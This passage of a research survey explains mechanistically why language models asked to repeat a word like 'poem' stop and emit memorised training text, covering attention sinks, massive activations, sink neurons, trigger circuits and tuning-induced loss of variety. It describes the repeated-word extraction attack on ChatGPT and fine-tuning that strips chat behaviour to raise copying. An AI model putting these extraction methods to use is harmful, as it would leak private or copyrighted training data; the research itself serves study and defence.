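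*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a common explanation. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. If most of the weight goes to a token with a very short value vector, the sink, the head adds little to the model's computation and is almost switched off. Suppose that the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and all the others have length 5. If the head puts 95 per cent of its weight on the first token, its output has a length of at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 5, or about 0.35. If it spread all its weight over the other tokens, the output could be as long as 5.

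Barbero and colleagues found an attention head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. In their example, the beginning-of-sequence token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

They argue that sinks also keep tokens distinct. Every layer mixes information between positions, and after enough mixing the hidden states would become hard to tell apart. To test this, they changed one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. The change affected the other tokens much more when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token.

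The first token becomes a sink even if it is an ordinary word. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the share of heads that give the first token more than 30 per cent of their attention on average. They tried natural text, random tokens and a single token repeated throughout:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
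| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The attention sink remains when the input is random tokens, which have no meaning as a text. Repeating a single token removes the sink in every model tested except GPT2-XL. Gu and colleagues also found that chat tuning makes little difference to sinks, so a chat model's sinks come largely from its base model.

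### Massive activations

Most sinks also have massive activations, which can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these activations through models from the Llama and Qwen families. A block of neurons in one or two early layers adds the large values. They stay in the hidden state through the middle of the network, until a late block adds similar values with the opposite sign and cancels them.

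Sun and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary at the first position and checked whether it developed massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65 per cent of tokens did, and the share was at least 98.4 per cent in each of the seven models. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions. The exceptions were mostly rare characters that seldom appeared in the training data.

In Llama 2 7B, the early block multiplies two quantities that both depend on its input. For each affected coordinate, its output is roughly

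$$\text{output} \approx \lambda\,(s^{\top} h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the token's hidden state after the model has rescaled it to a standard length, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. Doubling the match between $h$ and $s$ therefore quadruples the output. A first token matches $s$ well because it can attend only to itself, so the attention layer applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. Full stops and line breaks sometimes develop massive activations in the middle of a text, since many early heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

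Before each later block, the model rescales the hidden state again, and the massive coordinates make the others very small by comparison. If the ordinary part of a state has length 10 and the massive part has length 1,000, rescaling the whole state to length 1 shrinks the ordinary part to about 0.01. Sun and colleagues found that the states of tokens with massive activations pointed in almost the same direction after the early block, although they had differed before it.

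The theorem and the conjecture are compatible. A lone "poem" and a beginning-of-sequence token start with different vectors, but the model's states for the two are nearly the same from an early layer onwards. If the state for a run of repeated "poem" tokens approaches the state for a lone "poem", it therefore also approaches the state for a beginning-of-sequence token.

Nasr and colleagues measured the match in the last layer, and Llama 2 7B has already cancelled the massive activations by then. The similarity probably remains because the middle layers received nearly identical inputs for the two tokens and so added nearly identical outputs to their hidden states. This is an inference from how the layers work, and the LLaMA test did not check it.

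Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that massive activations arise abruptly in one layer and that attention sinks appear in the next. In Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, the first token's state after that layer was nearly the same whatever the input, even though the model has no beginning-of-sequence token. They attribute the abrupt rise in activations to the neurons and the rescaling step together.

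A model can have sinks without massive activations, even though the order of events suggests that the activations cause the sinks. Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. Adding an extra rescaling step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but hardly changed the share of sinks, which went from 46.0 to 44.7 per cent. A finding about massive activations in one model may therefore be weak evidence about attention in a model with a different design.

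### The circuit in LLaMA-2

Yona and colleagues connected this machinery to repeated words. They describe a circuit with three steps, which they worked out mainly in LLaMA-2:

1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Many of its heads give a token a low score for itself and higher scores for other tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output differs from that of later tokens. A single neuron in the first layer can separate the two groups perfectly.
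2. A sink neuron in an early layer responds to this mark and writes very large values into the token's hidden state.
3. Heads in later layers give the enlarged token a large share of their attention.

The first step detects a token that can attend only to itself, which works well for finding the first token in ordinary text. It also detects tokens in a long run of one repeated token, because a token attending to another copy has the same effect as attending to itself.

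A small calculation shows why the run has to be long. Suppose that a head gives a score of 4 to any different token and 0 to a copy of the current one. After a beginning-of-sequence token and $n$ copies of "poem", the beginning-of-sequence token's share of the attention at the last copy is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + n}.$$

Copies of "poem" supply 15 per cent of the head's output after ten copies, 65 per cent after a hundred and 95 per cent after a thousand. By then, the last copy looks almost like a token that has attended only to itself.

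Yona and colleagues measured how many copies it took to produce a sink in four models:

| Model | Copies needed | Layer with sink neurons | Sink neurons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | third | 1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | second | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | second | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | second | 2 |

For LLaMA-2, this is the layer where Sun and colleagues later located the source of the massive activations. The number of copies needed varies ninefold between models, but a small difference in the gap in scores could explain this. In the calculation above, the number grows exponentially with the gap, so a gap of 6.2 instead of 4 would multiply it by nine. Nobody has checked whether the models differ in this way.

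### Switching off the sink neurons

Yona and colleagues identified the sink neurons by finding those that added the most to the hidden state of the beginning-of-sequence token. They then set these neurons' activations to zero and gave LLaMA-2 several different tokens, each repeated 1,200 times. The hidden states of both the beginning-of-sequence token and the repeated tokens shrank. The same intervention worked in LLaMA-1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

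This is causal evidence that the same neurons enlarge both kinds of token. A correlation would have been much weaker evidence, since many parts of a network could respond to a first token and a repeated token for unrelated reasons.

But the experiment measured the size of hidden states, and a model could in principle leave the task whether or not they are large. The best evidence about the output comes from a fix that Yona and colleagues based on the same neurons. They report that it reduced the problem in two examples from LLaMA-1, which are too few to show how much of the behaviour depends on this circuit.

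### Value-non-mixing

Kiya and colleagues tested what about the first position triggers massive activations. They separately varied three ways a first token differs from later ones: it is often a special marker, it has the first position number, and it can attend only to itself.

Moving the beginning-of-sequence token to the 16th position created an attention sink there, but the ordinary word that was now first also became a sink. The beginning-of-sequence token is therefore sufficient to create a sink but not necessary. Changing the position number in the first token's key did not substantially weaken the sink in any of five models, so the position number is probably not the main cause.

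They then took ordinary text and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. This turned it into a sink for a large share of heads:

| Model | Heads with a sink at token 16, normally | After forcing it to attend to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Restricting the intervention to the first three layers produced at least 90 per cent of the full effect. Intervening only in the middle or late layers had almost no effect. This agrees with Yona and colleagues' finding of a circuit in the early layers, and extends it to models they did not study.

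When a token attends only to itself, all the attention weight goes to one position, and the output contains only one value vector. Kiya and colleagues proposed that the second effect is the one that matters, and called it value-non-mixing. The two effects normally occur together, but repeated tokens make it possible to separate them.

Suppose a head at the third position of three-token texts made from "poem" and "cat" gives the three tokens weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The value vector of "poem" is (1, 0) and that of "cat" is (0, 1).

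| Text | Calculation at the third token | Output |
|---|---|---|
| poem poem poem | 0.2 (1, 0) + 0.3 (1, 0) + 0.5 (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| poem cat poem | 0.2 (1, 0) + 0.3 (0, 1) + 0.5 (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| cat poem poem | 0.2 (0, 1) + 0.3 (1, 0) + 0.5 (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) |

A single "poem" at the start of a text would also give (1, 0). In the first row, the head spreads its attention over three positions, but the output is the same as if the last token had attended only to itself. One "cat" anywhere before the last token would change the output.

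This fits Kiya and colleagues' finding that, in runs of 64 tokens, one different token was enough to make the massive activations subside. In Llama-3.2-3B, attention in the uniform run was spread over many positions, so the model's response evidently depends much more on the content of the average than on which positions received attention.

The first step in Yona and colleagues' account relies on heads in LLaMA-2 that give low scores to copies of the same token. Such heads are unnecessary when the input is only one repeated token, because all the value vectors are identical and any set of attention weights produces the same average. This also explains why 64 tokens were enough for Kiya and colleagues when Yona and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands. The shorter runs had no beginning-of-sequence token, so all their value vectors were the same. When that token or an instruction comes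 first, the average always includes some different value vectors, and the run has to grow until they hardly affect it.

Gu and colleagues had already proved the case in which every token is the same in 2024. If position affects only the attention scores, identical tokens start with identical vectors, and every layer gives them identical outputs. So when the first copy has massive activations, all the others have them too. Attention is then divided among the copies. If 64 tokens shared it equally, each would get less than 2 per cent, far below the 30 per cent that counts as a sink. This explains why Gu and colleagues' table contains zeros even though repetition does not switch the mechanism off.

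*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM. With repeated tokens, the hidden states, queries, keys and values had nearly the same size and spread at every position, and every position behaved like an attention sink.

Kiya and colleagues define value-non-mixing as all or nothing and leave a graded definition to later work. Describing real prompts requires a graded definition, because they always contain something besides the repeated word. Yona and colleagues found that certain pairs of different tokens also produce unusually large hidden states in LLaMA-2, which suggests that the value vectors need not be exactly identical.

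### From a first-token state to a new text

None of these experiments traces the process through to the model's output, but together they suggest how a model might lose the instruction, stop copying the word and start new text.

Once the copies of "poem" have become sinks, later heads give them higher attention scores. In the earlier dilution example, the instruction still had 45 per cent of the attention after 250 copies. If the copies' scores then rose by 5, the instruction's share would fall to about half a per cent. In a chat model, the template that labels the speakers also comes before the repeated words, so the model would lose most of its access to both the assistant role and the request to repeat.

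The copying mechanism would also weaken. When massive activations dominate a hidden state, rescaling shrinks everything else in it, including the information about the preceding token that induction heads need. The model still has to predict what follows the last copy, whose state now resembles that of a first token. From millions of documents, the model has learned that a first token tends to be followed by the rest of a new text.

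The early block could also explain why the change is abrupt. Suppose the ordinary part of a hidden state has length 10 and the block adds a massive part of length $1000a^2$, where $a$ measures how well the token matches the trigger direction.

| Match $a$ | Length of massive part | Its share of the squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 90 | 99% |

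These numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the squared term and the rescaling. As the instruction's influence fades, the match may improve slowly while the state changes from almost entirely ordinary to almost entirely massive over a short stretch of the run. The theorems alone imply only a gradual change.

Researchers could test this on an open model by recording the size of the hidden state and the probability of repeating the word at every step of a run. If the explanation is right, the probability should drop sharply when the size of the hidden state jumps. They could then switch off the sink neurons just before that point and see whether the model keeps repeating the word.

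### Cases that do not fit

Long runs of some words, such as "dust", do not trigger the circuit in LLaMA-2, even though nearly every token in the vocabulary develops massive activations when it comes first. Yona and colleagues conclude only that other factors are involved.

They also say that, among the models they studied, only LLaMA-2's first attention layer behaved this way. All four models have sink neurons, but it is less clear how the others mark a first token. Value-non-mixing is a more general explanation, though repeated tokens had a weaker effect in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Pythia 1B.

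The result for Pythia doesn't support a simple link between the strength of this circuit and how readily a model leaves the task. If circuit strength determined this, Pythia should have been among the more stable models, but Pythia 1.4B left the task far more often than OPT 1.3B. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different Pythia models and only one experiment let the model generate text.

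GPT-2 detects the first position differently. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the smallest version, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. On average, 56.3 per cent of later tokens' attention went to the first position. When the researchers replaced the first position's vector with the second's, the figure fell to 1.7 per cent. When they instead erased the first token's identity, attention to the first position was 56.1 per cent.

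In a model with learned position vectors, copies of a word never start out identical, so the model does not process each copy as if it were the first token. This explains why GPT2-XL kept its attention sink when Gu and colleagues gave it repeated tokens. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different designs produce sinks through different circuits. OPT also uses learned position vectors, but OPT 1.3B left the task in many attempts, so at least one other mechanism must be able to make a model stop repeating.

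The number of copies needed is another difficulty. The four models in the table needed between 450 and 4,000 copies to produce a sink, but ChatGPT often left the task after fewer than 200, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct became unstable at about 250. Pythia-12b produced its text about 3D printing after only 50 copies of "as".

The Pythia case may still fit this explanation. Pythia's software does not normally add a beginning-of-sequence token, and the input that Yona and colleagues describe contains only the repeated word. If every token in the input is the same, the proof by Gu and colleagues implies that the 50th copy has the same state as the first. The model would then continue as if it had read a single "as", without the number of repetitions having to reach a threshold.

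That reasoning does not explain ChatGPT's behavior, because ChatGPT always received a template and a request before the repeated tokens. It may have needed fewer copies because of a smaller gap in attention scores, a different circuit, or an unlucky random draw. OpenAI has not published the design of gpt-3.5-turbo, including how it encodes position, so outside researchers cannot tell whether it contained the circuit described above.

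## Why is some of the text that follows stored text?

This is the least understood of the four steps from the request to a copied passage. Yona and colleagues traced how repeated words set off the attention-sink circuit, but they say it is still unclear how that leads to leaked training data. Their example, from Pythia-12b, rephrases a web page rather than copying it.

Storage alone does not explain the output, because a model can store a passage and never write it out. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), some memorised passages do not come out reliably under any prompt. An explanation also has to show how a model that has just stopped repeating "poem" starts writing a passage it has stored.

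There are three possible explanations. The model may be starting a new text, as it would with an empty prompt, and some of the texts it starts are stored ones. It may have lost the chat behaviour that normally keeps stored text out of its answers. Or it may be so uncertain about the next token that it begins to produce stored passages. All three could be true of the same answer, but they imply different rates of copying.

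### Starting a new text

If a long repetition puts a model in the state it is in at the start of a text, the model should copy about as often as a base model with no prompt. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured copying in several open models. With no prompt, or with one common word, they reproduced about as much training text as when given the true opening of a training document, and sometimes more. In OLMo 3's unprompted outputs, the longest copied stretch averaged 53.4 tokens, twice the average for true openings. The models copied much less when prompted with ordinary sentences.

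The result for a single word is especially relevant because Yona and colleagues' theorem implies that a long run of "poem" leaves the model in nearly the same state as one "poem". A model in that state would copy far more stored text than one answering a normal request, and ChatGPT did.

The size of the effect on ChatGPT is harder to explain. After a repeated word, it copied roughly 3.5 times as much as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did under ordinary prompts. A restart should raise the chat model only to the level of its non-chat relative. But the non-chat model was continuing snippets of Wikipedia, and a model may copy more when it starts without a prompt. On one measure in the 2026 study, OLMo 3 scored nearly three times as high without a prompt (0.025) as with true openings (0.009). The excess in ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence against a restart. OpenAI has not released the base model, so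 outsiders cannot measure its unprompted rate.

Results from open models are a bigger problem for this explanation. *Retracing the Past* compared several kinds of input on three base models, with 500 runs of each. The table gives the share of runs that contained an exact copy of at least 50 tokens.

| Input | LLaMA 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to repeat a word | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
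| End-of-text marker, repeated | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Short fragment of Wikipedia | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |

The second row comes closest to directly testing the conjecture that a repeated word imitates the marker between documents. Across the three models, the real marker led to ten copies in 1,500 runs and a repeated word led to one. Repetition seems to imitate the marker poorly, and the marker itself triggers copying much less often than a fragment of text does.

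Two features of the experiment may have lowered these numbers. The paper's own method limited each answer to 512 new tokens and always picked the most probable next token. If the same settings applied to every row, a model that repeated a word 400 times had room for only 112 more tokens. Always picking the most probable token would also have produced nearly the same text whenever the model started from nearly the same state, so 500 runs could be equivalent to far fewer independent attempts.

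When Nasr and colleagues used prompts containing "poem" or "book", ChatGPT produced whole poems and paragraphs from novels. Sexually explicit words made explicit text more likely. This is consistent with the model continuing a text that opens with the repeated word. But the model's input also still contains hundreds of copies of "poem", and any mention of poetry makes a poem more likely. Comparing what a base model writes after one "poem" with what it writes after 500 would help to distinguish the two explanations.

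Topic does not explain every case. In the repetition test, Llama 2 70B produced only one exact copy, a psalm ("The Lord is my shepherd"), and it followed a repeated currency symbol.

A restart would also help a model recall stored text if its memory of a passage depends on the passage's opening words. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, 2 per cent of them from old books. Each training sequence was 8,192 tokens long, and the researchers controlled how often each book extract appeared. The models recalled an extract best when prompted with a short piece from the beginning of the sequence. Recall fell sharply when the prompt came from slightly further in, and a longer prompt only partly made up for this.

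The researchers then retrained the smallest model so that it could not attend to the beginning-of-sequence token. Its recall from the beginning of a sequence hardly changed, so the first words were enough for recall without that token. This agrees with the finding that almost any token becomes an attention sink when it comes first. The result may be less relevant to models trained on sequences that join many short documents, because most of those documents begin partway through a sequence.

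However, a restarted model does not have to begin with stored text. Nasr and colleagues trained OpenAI models further to complete text, and found that the first copied token was, on average, number 71 in gpt-3.5-turbo's outputs and number 104 in GPT-4's. These models usually wrote some unmemorised text before reproducing a stored passage.

### Losing the chat behaviour

ChatGPT had stored many passages that it did not complete when given their openings, although a related non-chat model completed most of them. If repeating a word removes whatever prevented ChatGPT from completing these passages, it should increase copying in chat models and have little effect on copying in base models.

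Nasr and colleagues showed that removing chat behaviour is enough to cause copying, even without repeated words. The text-completion training they gave GPT-4 also worked on gpt-3.5-turbo. Training on examples from The Pile raised the share of copied tokens in its output from 0.08 to 4.27 per cent, more than repetition had produced. Training on passages that ChatGPT had emitted while repeating words raised it to 16.87 per cent. None of the 50-token stretches in this last model's output came from the new examples, so it was recalling text from its original training.

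The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 2, for which Meta released both base and chat versions. The table shows the share of tokens that were part of copied passages.

| Size | Base model | Chat model | Chat model trained on The Pile | Chat model trained on ChatGPT's copied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.70% | 0% | 0.06% | 0.30% |
| 13B | 1.40% | 0% | 0.10% | 0.95% |
| 70B | 4.11% | 0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

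Chat tuning suppressed copying at every model size, and further training reversed only part of the effect. A chat model can therefore lose some of its chat behaviour and still copy much less than its base model. Gemini 1.5 Pro often left the task but copied little, perhaps because its tuning still influenced what it wrote.

*Retracing the Past* also gave repetition requests to three chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 families. None produced a copy in 500 runs, even when the search allowed ten wrong tokens. The paper does not report how often they left the task, so they may have kept their chat behaviour, or lost it without copying stored text.

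This explanation accounts well for the difference between ChatGPT and the base models, but not for why a base model would copy less after a repeated word than after other prompts.

### Confusion

*Retracing the Past* proposes that models emit training data when they are highly uncertain. The paper reports that a sustained rise in entropy preceded stored text when Llama 2 70B stopped repeating a word, while departures into nonsense typically had a smaller or shorter rise. It treats high entropy as necessary but not sufficient for the leak.

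For repetition, this claim rests on one run in 500 (0.2 per cent), the one that produced the psalm. The looser search, which allowed up to ten wrong tokens, found no others. One success in 500 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.005 to 1.1 per cent, and a single case cannot show what usually happens before a stored passage.

The appendix gives average entropies, but only for other kinds of input. With random tokens as the prompt, entropy averaged 6.64 bits over the five tokens before a stored passage and 6.10 bits in runs without stored text. The difference is small, equivalent to choosing among about 100 equally likely tokens instead of 69. For chat models trained further and then given Wikipedia fragments, the averages were 7.21 and 3.81 bits, equivalent to about 148 and 14 tokens.

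The two averages in each pair come from different places in the answer. For runs with stored text, the researchers measured the five tokens just before the copied passage, wherever it began. For the other runs, they measured the first five tokens of the answer. The opening of an answer may be easier to predict because it continues the fragment in the prompt. A fair comparison would use the same position in both groups.

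The paper does not report how many runs these averages cover. If the figures for the chat models come from its main experiments, they cover at most 13 runs, because the method produced only 13 exact copies across all three models.

Entropy should also rise in a restart, because many words are possible at the start of a new text, so a spike would come before any new text, stored or not. To support the confusion explanation, researchers would need to show that entropy rose more before stored text than in the hundreds of other runs where Llama 2 70B left the task. The paper reports this difference but gives no averages for those other runs.

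Experiments that change the input provide better evidence. Random tokens, which should leave a model very uncertain, led Llama 2 70B to produce 54 copies, compared with one for repetition. An automated search for inputs that keep the model as uncertain as possible roughly doubled the rate again, to 22.2 per cent. But fragments of Wikipedia did almost as well as random tokens on all three base models, even though ordinary prose should leave a model less uncertain. Both kinds of input may work because they are more likely than a repeated word to contain something that triggers a stored passage.

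### Triggers

*Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises work by Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that certain sequences of tokens in a prompt act as triggers. The model's lower layers encode some of the important tokens in the passage that follows, and its general language ability fills in the rest. A stored paragraph is therefore spread over many triggers rather than held in one place in the model.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, asked whether the parts of a model that start a stored passage also continue it. They used GPT-Neo 125M and 4,047 Wikipedia passages that it could complete perfectly. They shortened each prompt until the model no longer followed the stored wording, which showed where recall depended on a single token. Then they swapped internal signals between pairs of similar prompts to find which connections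 changed the output.

A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43 per cent of the total, largely controlled whether the model started a stored passage. Disrupting it also stopped passages already under way. The model then chose the stored token in 12 per cent of cases, down from 97 per cent. A circuit of 14 connections controlled continuation but did poorly at starting a passage.

The researchers also found it easier to use the circuits to prevent recall than to cause it. Disrupting the continuation circuit, which they had found using Wikipedia, reduced recall of computer code, emails and web pages. Trying to induce recall of these other kinds of text had much less effect. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger circuit determines when the model uses stored text, while the text is spread widely through the network.

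This would explain how a model can store a great deal of text and still almost never emit it after leaving the task. Leaving the task lets the model write something new, but it starts a stored passage only if the right trigger comes up. Lasy and colleagues report that earlier researchers found an attention head in the same small model that focuses on rare tokens and is important for recall. Random tokens include many rare ones, unlike a run of "poem". If large models work in the same way, random tokens could prompt recall whether or not they confuse the model.

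The evidence for a trigger circuit is still limited. GPT-Neo 125M is hundreds of times smaller than Llama 2 70B, and the circuits performed badly when the researchers replaced signals with zeros or averages instead of swapping them between matched prompts. No one has looked for such a circuit in a model that has just stopped repeating a word.

### Why does a stored passage keep going?

Once a model is partway through a passage it has memorised well, each token makes the next one nearly certain. Xu and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token. A perplexity of 1 means the model is certain and correct at every step.

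The table uses their results for the 8-billion-parameter model, measured on the 500 tokens that followed a 500-token prompt. The last column is a simple calculation that assumes random sampling and the same probability at every step.

| Times seen in training | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Chance of 50 correct tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 | 6% | practically zero |
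| 8 | 3.43 | 29% | practically zero |
| 64 | 1.023 | 98% | 32% |
| 128 | 1.012 | 99% | 55% |

Some passages that a model has seen only eight times will be much easier to recall than the average suggests, because passages vary in difficulty. Greedy decoding also reproduces stored text more reliably than random sampling, because the correct token only has to be the most probable one. Top-p sampling has a similar effect when it excludes all the alternatives, which is also how it can keep a model in a repetition loop.

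A stored passage and a repetition loop both have low entropy, and both sustain themselves because the text so far strongly predicts the next token. A loop copies from the input, while a stored passage comes from the model's training.

Developers can test this chain of predictions by breaking it during training. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes how the developers left selected tokens out of the loss, so the models never learned to predict them in that context. The models' recall of book extracts stayed at the level expected for unrelated texts, however often the extracts had appeared in training.

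The model can also move from one stored text to another. ChatGPT sometimes merged the wording of two software licences. When two licences share a phrase, the words that follow it in either licence are a likely continuation, so the model can start in one and continue in the other.

When a model fails to recall a text, it often repeats itself. Xu and colleagues measured the share of distinct tokens in 500-token outputs. When the prompts came from extracts that the 8-billion-parameter model had seen 128 times, the share was 0.54, about the same as in the books. It was 0.25 for extracts the model had seen once, because the model kept returning to the same phrases or themes. They conclude that weak memory is one cause of repetitive text. Base models often produce similar repetition after they stop repeating a word, as LLaMA-1 did in its passage about the 19th century. *Retracing the Past* found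 repeated sentences in many of its divergent outputs.

### What makes a model store a passage?

How much of a passage a model can reproduce depends heavily on how many times the passage appears in training and on the size of the model. Xu and colleagues gave their models the first 50 tokens of each book extract and measured the longest continuation with every token correct. They used 500 extracts at each level of exposure.

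| Times seen | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens |
| 16 | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens | 7,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens | 7,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |

These are the best results in each group. Model size matters more for the typical extract. After 128 exposures, the 8B model reproduced 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 of the 500 extracts, while the 3B model did so for three. No model reproduced 50 tokens of an extract it had seen fewer than eight times.

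A passage can appear often in training because many websites carry it, which helps explain the licences and legal notices in ChatGPT's output, or because the developer trains on the same collection several times. Nasr and colleagues examined models trained for between 1 and 44 passes over a web collection, and could extract a larger share of the data from those with more passes. They speculate that ChatGPT had many passes too. Developers often train a fairly small model for a long time because it is then cheaper to run, and the supply of good text is limited. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained gpt-3.5-turbo, so this explanation for why it copied so much remains a guess.

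Removing duplicates does not always reduce copying. The developers of Pythia trained a second version of each model on a collection with duplicate documents removed. Under ordinary prompts, copied passages made up 0.453 per cent of the tokens from the original 1.4B model and 0.578 per cent from the second version. For the 6.9B models, the figures were 0.548 and 0.596 per cent. Nasr and colleagues think the removal was too coarse to prevent memorisation, but they do not know why the rate went up.

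Model size only partly predicts how much a model copies. Mistral 7B copied more than seven times as much as Falcon 7B under the same prompts, although differences in how well the comparison text covered their training data may explain part of this gap. Scores on standard ability tests did not predict copying.

The text a model has stored can also change during training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tracked sequences that a one-billion-parameter OLMo model could complete at one point in its training, and found that the model could complete a smaller share of them at other points. Some of this is a selection effect, since the researchers chose sequences the model could complete at that point, but the result still means that a list of stored passages describes one version of a model.

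### Why do some words draw out more than others?

Asking ChatGPT to repeat "company" led to stored text 164 times as often as asking it to repeat "know". Nasr and colleagues found two reasons for such differences. Some words make the model leave the task less often, and some lead to less stored text even when it does leave. These effects multiply, so if one word were 13 times as likely as another to make the model leave the task, and 13 times as likely to lead to stored text once it left, it would lead to stored text 169 times as often overall. The researchers do not report how much each factor contributed.

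A restart could explain some of the second factor. If the model continues as though a text had opened with "company", it may soon produce a company profile or a legal notice. The web has many near-identical copies of these but few standard texts that open with "know".

Meaning cannot fully explain the differences between tokens, though. The letters "b" and "j" were among the most productive tokens and "u" and "h" among the least, and it is hard to see why texts that open with one letter should be so much more familiar than texts that open with another. "With" was also much more productive than "to", although both are common prepositions.

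The first factor may have more to do with the attention-sink circuit, which some repeated words, such as "dust" in LLaMA-2, do not trigger. Nobody has tested, word by word, whether the tokens that trigger the circuit most easily are also the ones that lead to stored text.

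## Do other failures of generation work the same way?

When a model stops repeating "poem", the probability of another "poem" drops sharply and the model begins a new text. In a few models, some of that text is stored. Other failures share some of these features. Chat models tell the same few jokes, a translation system has translated a repeated word as a prophecy, and image generators sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data. But similar output is weak evidence of a shared cause, since Mahaut and Franzon found that even identical loops can depend on different attention heads.

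### Loss of variety across answers

When a chat model tells the same joke in separate conversations, the earlier copies are not in its context, so they cannot reinforce the later ones as they would in a repetition loop. The model must already assign high probability to a few jokes before it writes anything.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how strongly tuning narrows the next-token distribution. They averaged its entropy over whole answers and converted the result into an effective number of choices per token:

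$$B = e^{\bar{H}},$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy, computed with natural logarithms. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuned models typically had between a half and a fifth as many effective choices as their base models. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the number could fall from 12 to 1.2. Twelve choices at each of the first five tokens allow about 250,000 different openings, while 1.2 choices allow two or three.

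A base model also becomes much more predictable if its answer begins with a few words in the style of a chat model. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that tuning mostly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable text the base model could already produce.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the narrowing to the human ratings that developers use for tuning. People tend to prefer familiar text, so a rater may choose the more conventional of two equally good answers. The researchers call this typicality bias. In their model, the reward $R$ for an answer is

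$$R = Q + \alpha \log P_{\text{base}} + \text{noise},$$

where $Q$ is the answer's real quality and $P_{\text{base}}$ is its probability under the base model. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters reward an answer for being predictable. To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same score for correctness, but raters tended to find the more predictable one more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

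Tuning searches for the model that earns the most reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model. In the ideal solution, the tuned model gives each answer the probability

$$P_{\text{tuned}} \propto P_{\text{base}}^{\,\gamma}\; e^{Q/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Among equally good answers, the second factor makes no difference, so only the power $\gamma$ matters. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If $\gamma$ is 5, the tuned model's probabilities are 92, 7 and 1 per cent.

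Models can still produce the other jokes. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Tuning had made the less typical answers unlikely without erasing them, and it did much the same to stored text in ChatGPT.

Biased ratings may not be necessary, however. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the training objective itself favours a few outputs under common settings, such as a weak penalty. The formula above shows how this can happen even when $\alpha$ is zero. With $\beta = 0.01$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

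Neither explanation accounts for variety lost before preference tuning begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed several versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

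| Version | Imitating example answers | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, for reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, for direct answers | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | only stage | 93% |

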